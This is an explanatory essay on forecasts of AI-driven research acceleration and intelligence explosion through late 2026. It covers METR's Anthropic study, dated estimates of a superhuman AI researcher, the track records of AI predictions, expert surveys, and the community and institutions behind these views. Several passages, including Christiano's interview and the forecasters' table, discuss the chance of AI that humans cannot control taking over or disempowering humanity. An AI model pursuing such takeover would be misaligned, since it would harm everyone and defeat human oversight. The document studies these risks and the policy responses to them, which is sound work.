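METR's investigation of Anthropic changed the forecasts again less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They concluded that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the group then used its model to reproduce the trend in *AI 2027* and found that the scenario reached the same speed only in about April 2027, which put reality five months ahead on this measure.

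In August even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. In November all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can match or beat top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, would arrive before 2028.

They used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
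|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend research taste in a straight line at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

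The February date is the least secure. Kokotajlo's August version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November, so the method relies on the few simulations that were fastest all along. In a typical simulation from that group, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of training on its own. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because the simulations they had kept before usually showed faster growth between May and November than the two requirements together imply.

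The straight-line method does not require any further acceleration. If AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, a SAR probably arrives by the end of 2027. That date depends on how good AI's taste is now and how quickly it improves with general progress.

### Why the model gave it less than 4%

AI had a much smaller role in the August inputs. Kokotajlo's estimates imply a coding uplift of about 2.5 by November. Under Kwa and Greenblatt's formulas, which are simpler than the group's model, that uplift makes research labour about 1.6 times as productive, software progress 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast under the same formulas, AI would have to make researchers about five times as productive.

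The December 2025 changes also pushed the model in this direction, since the biggest reason for its later dates was that AI would help less before coding was fully automated. The group was right to add diminishing returns, but it may have overcorrected elsewhere. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the miss by changing the model's inputs and structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

The model may not have been as wrong as it seems, because the 1.7 is also uncertain. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress accelerated by a factor of 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its own effect would be a factor of about 1.2 to 2.6. Using METR's lower estimate for all developers, it would be about 1.3.

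Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They noted that most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates too late. They added that staff may overstate how much AI helps them, which would make the dates too early.

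### Which inputs are measurements?

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizons, benchmark scores and company revenue | Measurement |
| Acceleration of Anthropic's progress | Measurement, but sensitive to assumptions about benchmark difficulty |
| Coding and research uplift | Mostly staff reports, which forecasters adjust by judgement |
| AI's 80% share of the acceleration | METR's guess, from evidence that is largely private |
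| Time horizon, uplift or revenue at which AI fully automates coding | Judgement |
| How fast research taste improves | Judgement, with some data from other skills and early tests |
| Speed-ups at each milestone in *AI 2027* | Judgement and small surveys |

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that experimental compute at twice its usual level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

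He also doubts the large uplifts that Anthropic's staff report. OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts to an uplift of about 1.3. That estimate leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and OpenAI may be behind Anthropic, but 1.3 is far below the twelvefold figure in Anthropic's polls. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

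The step from a SAR to AI that beats experts at everything depends even more on judgement. METR studied only AI research, as Tadepalli points out, so its findings are little evidence of whether an automated researcher could get the data it needs to master other fields. On LessWrong, Ron Bodkin built a variant of the November model that divides research taste into two skills: knowing which small-scale results will hold up at a larger scale, which an experiment can check, and knowing whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the rate in the group's model, but in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

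## How accurate have the forecasts been?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, so some of their forecasts can already be checked. The famous early ones were mostly too optimistic. Since about 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### The early dates

| Forecast | What it predicted | By when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
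| Good, 1962 | A machine that designs far better successors | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996, one version | Human-equivalent computers in 2021, infinite computing power four years later | 2025 | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky, 1996, another version | Human-equivalent computers | About 2035 | Open |
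| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ operations a second for about $1,000 | About 2020 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | The "infinity point" | About 2036 | Open |

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was far too optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy a computer of the speed he predicted, but on Cotra's figures for 2020, it paid for at most about a day of computing at that speed. His date of 2029 could still turn out right, because developers made up for the more expensive hardware with bigger budgets and better algorithms. Yudkowsky's 2025 date was also wrong, but the error counts for less because he said in 1998 that his series was only an illustration. Vinge's forecast has held up well, partly because he allowed a range of 25 years.

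Famous predictions may not be typical of what researchers thought at the time. In 1972 Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series at University College London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019), most of them correctly thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away.

### Do experts predict better than other people?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range. Experts often disagreed by 50 years, and their predictions were similar to those of non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

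The study also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy, which is little support for the law.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread one that recorded how each person arrived at a date, and whether the prediction relied on "expert authority". Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's background:

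| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. Every group except "others" tended to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. People who chose to work on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that using these optimistic groups brings the median date forward by around two decades, and that using volunteered statements instead of surveys brings it forward by less than one decade. The database also seems to count Michie's whole poll as one prediction, which gives all its cautious respondents together the same weight as a single enthusiast.

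### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. They also predicted 57% on MMLU, where the best model reached 68%. On a test of image recognition under deliberate tampering, progress was somewhat slower than they expected.

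The MATH result makes the forecasters' error look larger than it was, because it came out on the day the forecasts closed. If it had come out a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the best score in 2026. Its forecast implied only about a one-in-four chance of passing 50% by then.

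A year later the best score was 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) wrote that his own forecast and that of Metaculus, a crowd-forecasting site, were both close. He also judged that AI experts had done better than superforecasters, whose predictions for 2024 were still too low.

The superforecasters' predictions came from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

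| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky also gave odds that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16% (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. OpenAI's model worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

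Yudkowsky won, though he too had thought a gold unlikely. He had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight of Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, the relative weight of Christiano's view would have risen by only about a tenth, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so changing one's mind very little would also be reasonable. He treated a gold mainly as evidence about timelines, and wrote beforehand that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

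The tournament's participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. A researcher at Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated AI's benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic effects. Forecasters who underestimated AI's test results may therefore still have overestimated its influence on the world. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extension of the current trend.

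Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which the median forecast was about right on most benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

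### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), drew on 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Two earlier rounds asked the same question. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) report other surveys with similar definitions.

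| Survey | Asked in | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, first round | 2016 | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, second round | 2022 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, third round | 2023 | 2047 |

The median date hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A small group of researchers who had answered in 2016 were surveyed again in 2019, and their combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size could easily be chance in so small a group.

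The exact dates deserve little trust, because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the answer was 2116, almost 70 years later than when they asked about every *task*. People asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

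Some of the narrower forecasts have already proved wrong. In 2023, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took about three. Other forecasts were too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compared researchers' predictions with events, found that AI still couldn't provide telephone banking as well as a person, though the researchers' median forecast for this was 2022.

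Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, an intelligence explosion could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In every round since 2016, a majority gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chances of AI vastly better than people at every profession were 10% and 60% over the same periods.

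These answers barely changed between 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. Researchers apparently took that year's progress as evidence for the scale claim but not for the feedback claim.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest survey with forecast dates, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. With the 20% chance that it doesn't happen included, the experts' probability reaches 50% later, between 2050 and 2065.

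The same panel again underestimated near-term progress. The experts expected the best time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

In a later survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

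### Grading the scenarios

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 looks like", a scenario containing many predictions. The introduction to *AI 2027* says the scenario correctly predicted step-by-step reasoning, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but acknowledges that it got many things wrong. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it reads like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Both assessments come from people who worked on *AI 2027*, and neither includes a count of correct and incorrect predictions.

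*AI 2027* has had a more systematic check, though also from its own authors. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the real pace of change with the pace in the story. At a pace of 65%, what takes 12 months in the story takes about 18 in reality. These are some of the items they graded:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
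| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of coding time horizons | Two different curves | 1.04 times or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The last row has two answers because the forecasters published a graph with an error. Time horizons were on pace with the curve the forecasters' model implied, but well behind the published curve.

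In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, based on an average over categories of prediction. The mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but they considered these a worse guide. At the 65% pace, and allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the story's takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead of through 2027.

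By July they had more data and raised the estimate to about 75%. In August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, after dropping some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and with them the poor result on SWE-bench. They thought the story's early 2026 chapter, about the automation of coding, had held up very well. They called the mid-2026 chapter more of a miss, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

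In August, the forecasters put one important measure, AI's uplift to research, far behind the story's timeline, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the uplift at the start. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, they put AI's effect on the pace of progress about five months ahead of that timeline. Much of the apparent change came from better measurement, so a grade for this item is weak evidence of how well anyone predicted it.

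Aschenbrenner's forecast is still unresolved. A two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness* on the EA Forum lists his prediction of AI that does the work of a researcher by 2027 as open, with 18 months left, and his prediction of an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 as pending. It also reports that AI companies' revenue was well below what he had projected.

### What a track record can show

The share of correct predictions depends heavily on which ones are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public claims. By September it had settled five, and only one was correct, the prediction that AI would win an olympiad gold medal. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly predictions, counts 33 of 69 as right and another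 13 as partly right.

Todd (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the Ledger's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months.

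Scorers disagree partly because they treat near misses differently. The Ledger marks as wrong a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. At Anthropic, the share passed 80% by May 2026. A pass-or-fail rule counts that the same as a forecast that was wrong by decades, but the size of the error matters more to someone trying to plan. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Amodei has also said that AI will be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed.

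Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmarks would not test the feedback claim. Nobody has yet observed either an intelligence explosion or AI taking over all of AI research without one following. Until one of these happens, forecasters with opposite views of the feedback can make almost the same predictions. For example, the constant and accelerating curves in *AI 2027*'s timeline model are only two weeks apart after two doublings, a gap well within the error of any measurement, but nearly 16 months apart after ten.

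The 2022 tournament is some evidence that skill at short-run forecasting doesn't carry over to the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI. Recent underestimates are a good reason to expect capabilities to arrive sooner than cautious forecasters think. They are much weaker evidence about *r*, because larger budgets and new training methods can push capabilities past expectations even if the returns to research are falling.

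## Who expects an intelligence explosion soon, and how did the idea spread?

The feedback claim has no track record yet, so people often judge it by who believes it. Many of the believers have known one another for years. They have worked for the same few organisations, taken money from the same donors and commented on each other's drafts. By 2026 the idea had also spread to AI companies' safety policies, a stock-market prospectus and some of the best-known scientists in the field.

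### From a mailing list to a network of institutes

People argued about Yudkowsky's halving series on the mailing list of the Extropians, technology enthusiasts of the 1990s who were interested in life extension, nanotechnology and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all posted there. When Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted to build a self-improving AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that such an AI would probably be disastrous unless its designers first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

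Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which gave the subject a place in a university. The institute sponsored Overcoming Bias and had Hanson as a research associate. Oxford closed it in 2024, but one of its offshoots, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is still active. Hanson and Yudkowsky repeated their original debate in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. According to a sponsor's notice in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the firm planned a new panel on the question for October 2026, with Kokotajlo, Erdil, Greenblatt and Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla.

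In 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, would not recommend giving to the Singularity Institute. He later changed his mind about much of this. The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, grew out of GiveWell and mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It went on to give MIRI millions of dollars. It also employed Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson while they wrote the reports behind the compute-based forecasts, and was an early funder of Epoch AI.

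The newer groups drew on the same people:

| Person | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center | US AI Safety Institute, then back at the Alignment Research Center and on OpenAI's board |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center | Founded METR, which began as a team at the center |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy | METR |
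| Tom Davidson | Open Philanthropy | Forethought |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's board | Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Impacts, then OpenAI | AI Futures Project |
| Ege Erdil | Epoch AI | Google DeepMind |

Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, has similar roots. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members came to see advanced AI as the most important problem to work on.

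### How the idea reached the companies

People who warned about superintelligence also helped start the companies now trying to build it. DeepMind's founders met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Altman wrote in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, and that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

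Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board. In the grant announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, also advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to MIRI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested too.

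Anthropic then wrote the idea into its rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that ties safety measures to what its models can do. METR's staff had promoted policies of this kind while they were still part of the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version to September 2023 and version 3.4 to July 8, 2026. Cotra summarises the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as two conditions:

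1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic can meet the first condition before any model has doubled the pace, because it only has to expect a doubling. But it has to compare today's pace with its fastest earlier stretch, not with an average, which makes the condition harder to meet. METR's central estimate of 1.9 times is close enough to 2 that these details could determine whether the condition is met.

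In early November, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After METR's assessment came out on November 5, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. On November 9, it had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 saying that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the safety document is about a single model, while the statement to investors is about where the research is heading.

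Crossing the early warning threshold doesn't mean that a catastrophe is close. METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for AI legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, describes two steps Anthropic took at the same time. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

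This is a direct attempt to control what Ord calls generation time. If one round of improvement takes three months and nothing else happens during the wait, a 14-day wait makes the round about 15% longer and a 90-day wait nearly doubles its length. A fixed wait matters more as the rounds get shorter. Under Ord's conditions, it also rules out infinite growth in finite time, though growth could still be very fast.

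### Where people stood in November 2026

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a view that many people in AI safety, effective altruism and LessWrong circles now share. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, the resulting feedback loop to produce superintelligence soon afterwards, and superintelligence to transform the world very quickly. Individual forecasts vary more than this summary suggests.

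| Who | What would happen | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | In 2027 | Slightly above 50% |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if nobody slows development | Within a year | About 1 in 3 |
| Christiano | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | Within a year | Closer to 10% than 1% |
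| Mowshowitz | AI able to take over AI research (SAR) | In 2027 | Somewhat below 50% |
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years | None given |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None given |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |

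Christiano's forecast drew the most attention. In a November 16 interview, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there was a reasonable chance that within a year companies would build AI that people could neither compete with nor control. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. He thought the leading companies could not safely slow down halfway through an intelligence explosion, because their security was so weak that someone could steal the models or the methods behind them. He therefore wanted the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they had fixed their security.

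This is a big change for Christiano, who spent years arguing for a gradual takeoff. In 2022 he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

Patel also changed his mind quickly. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he attributes the change largely to AI's progress in mathematics. He also cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. Their daily use of coding agents rose over the summer from about $1,000 to over $7,000 each. The increase is evidence of how much researchers want the agents' help, but it doesn't show how much faster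 they make progress.

Only the rows for Kokotajlo's and Erdil's 2029 forecasts can be compared directly. Those forecasts come from a debate that Patel hosted on November 27, where the two men agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that either number would justify serious preparation. Comparing Kokotajlo's 2027 with Erdil's 2040 makes the difference look much larger, because the first date is for AI research and the second is for full automation.

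Conditional forecasts are also hard to compare with unconditional ones. Christiano's 1 in 3 applies only if nobody slows development. Suppose he thought there was an even chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent superintelligence that year. His overall probability would then be about 1 in 6, which is lower than Erdil's 20%, even though Erdil is much more sceptical. Erdil's figure also covers a period about twice as long. Mowshowitz lists other dates that people mean by "timelines", including the first effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome.

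Some prominent sceptics give no date because they think the debate is about the wrong thing. The economics blogger Noah Smith writes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow down to prevent it. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a fuller alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society through gradual adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan rejects the label of AI sceptic and compares AI in scale to the Industrial Revolution. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone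 out of work.

When people took Anthropic's figures on automated research as a sign that an explosion was near, Narayanan objected that they were skipping several steps. Someone can delegate a task without automating it, automate every task without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making progress faster. Faster progress would still not amount to recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement would not amount to an explosion. He pointed to software companies that still need programmers and release products only moderately faster, even though AI writes nearly all their code. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

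He wrote this in September. METR's November assessment is evidence that automation has coincided with faster progress at Anthropic, but it doesn't bear on his last two steps.

### A small group citing itself?

Critics say that this community mistakes agreement among friends for evidence, and the acknowledgements in its writing give them some support. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or help on her post about Anthropic. In his essay on mathematics, Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for his part in the research and writing. Larsen and Greenblatt also co-wrote *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

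Researchers often share drafts, which can remove errors. The larger problem is that the forecasts rely on much of the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's study of Anthropic the biggest single influence on their new dates, and they also use a model by Davidson. Cotra's post is about the same study, and Patel cites it too, so their conclusions are not three independent confirmations. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3 times, the lowest figure that would not have surprised METR, all three would have to revise in the same direction.

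In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) says he had already begun to shorten his timelines when he heard Christiano's interview, which led him to shorten them further. He also defers to Christiano, citing his standing in the field as a reason to take the forecast seriously. Relying on an expert is reasonable when outsiders can't see the data, but the matching forecasts from Christiano, Patel and Häggström mostly reflect Christiano's view rather than three independent judgments.

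The community disagrees in public, often sharply. Hanson has opposed Yudkowsky since the 1990s, and titotal's criticism led the *AI 2027* forecasters to revise their model. Erdil, another dissenter, came from Epoch AI, and Patel answered objections to his essay on his podcast. But most of these disputes are about dates and probabilities, and people who think the whole subject is misguided seldom join in.

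Outside support was strongest in September, when Chan and colleagues published their paper on the feedback. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who all won the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*) and consider an explosion far from certain (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

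Their support makes it hard to dismiss the idea as the belief of one internet forum. But that support is less independent than it looks, because GovAI, which helped publish the paper, grew out of Bostrom's institute, and some of the main evidence comes from Anthropic. The paper also does not endorse a date such as 2027 for the explosion.

Two surveys show wider concern, but both are easy to overinterpret. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 25 people are a small sample, and someone can think a risk is severe without thinking it is likely.

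According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey thought an explosion was at least 50% likely. That overstates the result, because respondents were asked only whether the argument for an explosion was broadly correct. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so the stronger wording helps its case.

### Interests and prophecy

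The belief that their product may soon be the most important technology in history helps AI companies attract investors and staff, and makes them seem indispensable to governments. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the waiting period, according to Parekh.

The same belief can also hurt the financial interests of those who hold it. A six-week delay sets a company back against its competitors, and false statements in a share prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but is asking companies to pause some of their most valuable research. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. Commercial interest is a better explanation for some of the publicity than for the forecasts of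 people who want the companies to stop.

There are ideological interests too. A person who has spent twenty years preparing for an intelligence explosion has reasons to believe one is coming, and donors who fund work on the problem are unlikely to hire people who think it isn't real. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) calls the industry's leaders "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Amodei's latest essay partly fits this description, since he argues that the risks depend heavily on who builds AI and how. But he says they also depend on the societies that govern it, and asks for laws that would bind his own company.

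The forecasts resemble prophecy in other ways too. Believers expect a sudden event that will bring either disaster or abundance, and they think a few people saw it coming before everyone else. Some of the early dates have passed without it. Unlike most prophets, these forecasters give probabilities, publish their models and move their dates both earlier and later, as the AI Futures Project did within a single year. Armstrong and Sotala also found little evidence that people choose dates early enough for AI to save their own lives. Williams, who leans towards scepticism, thinks the community has forecast better than many of its critics and that no argument against its view is decisive.

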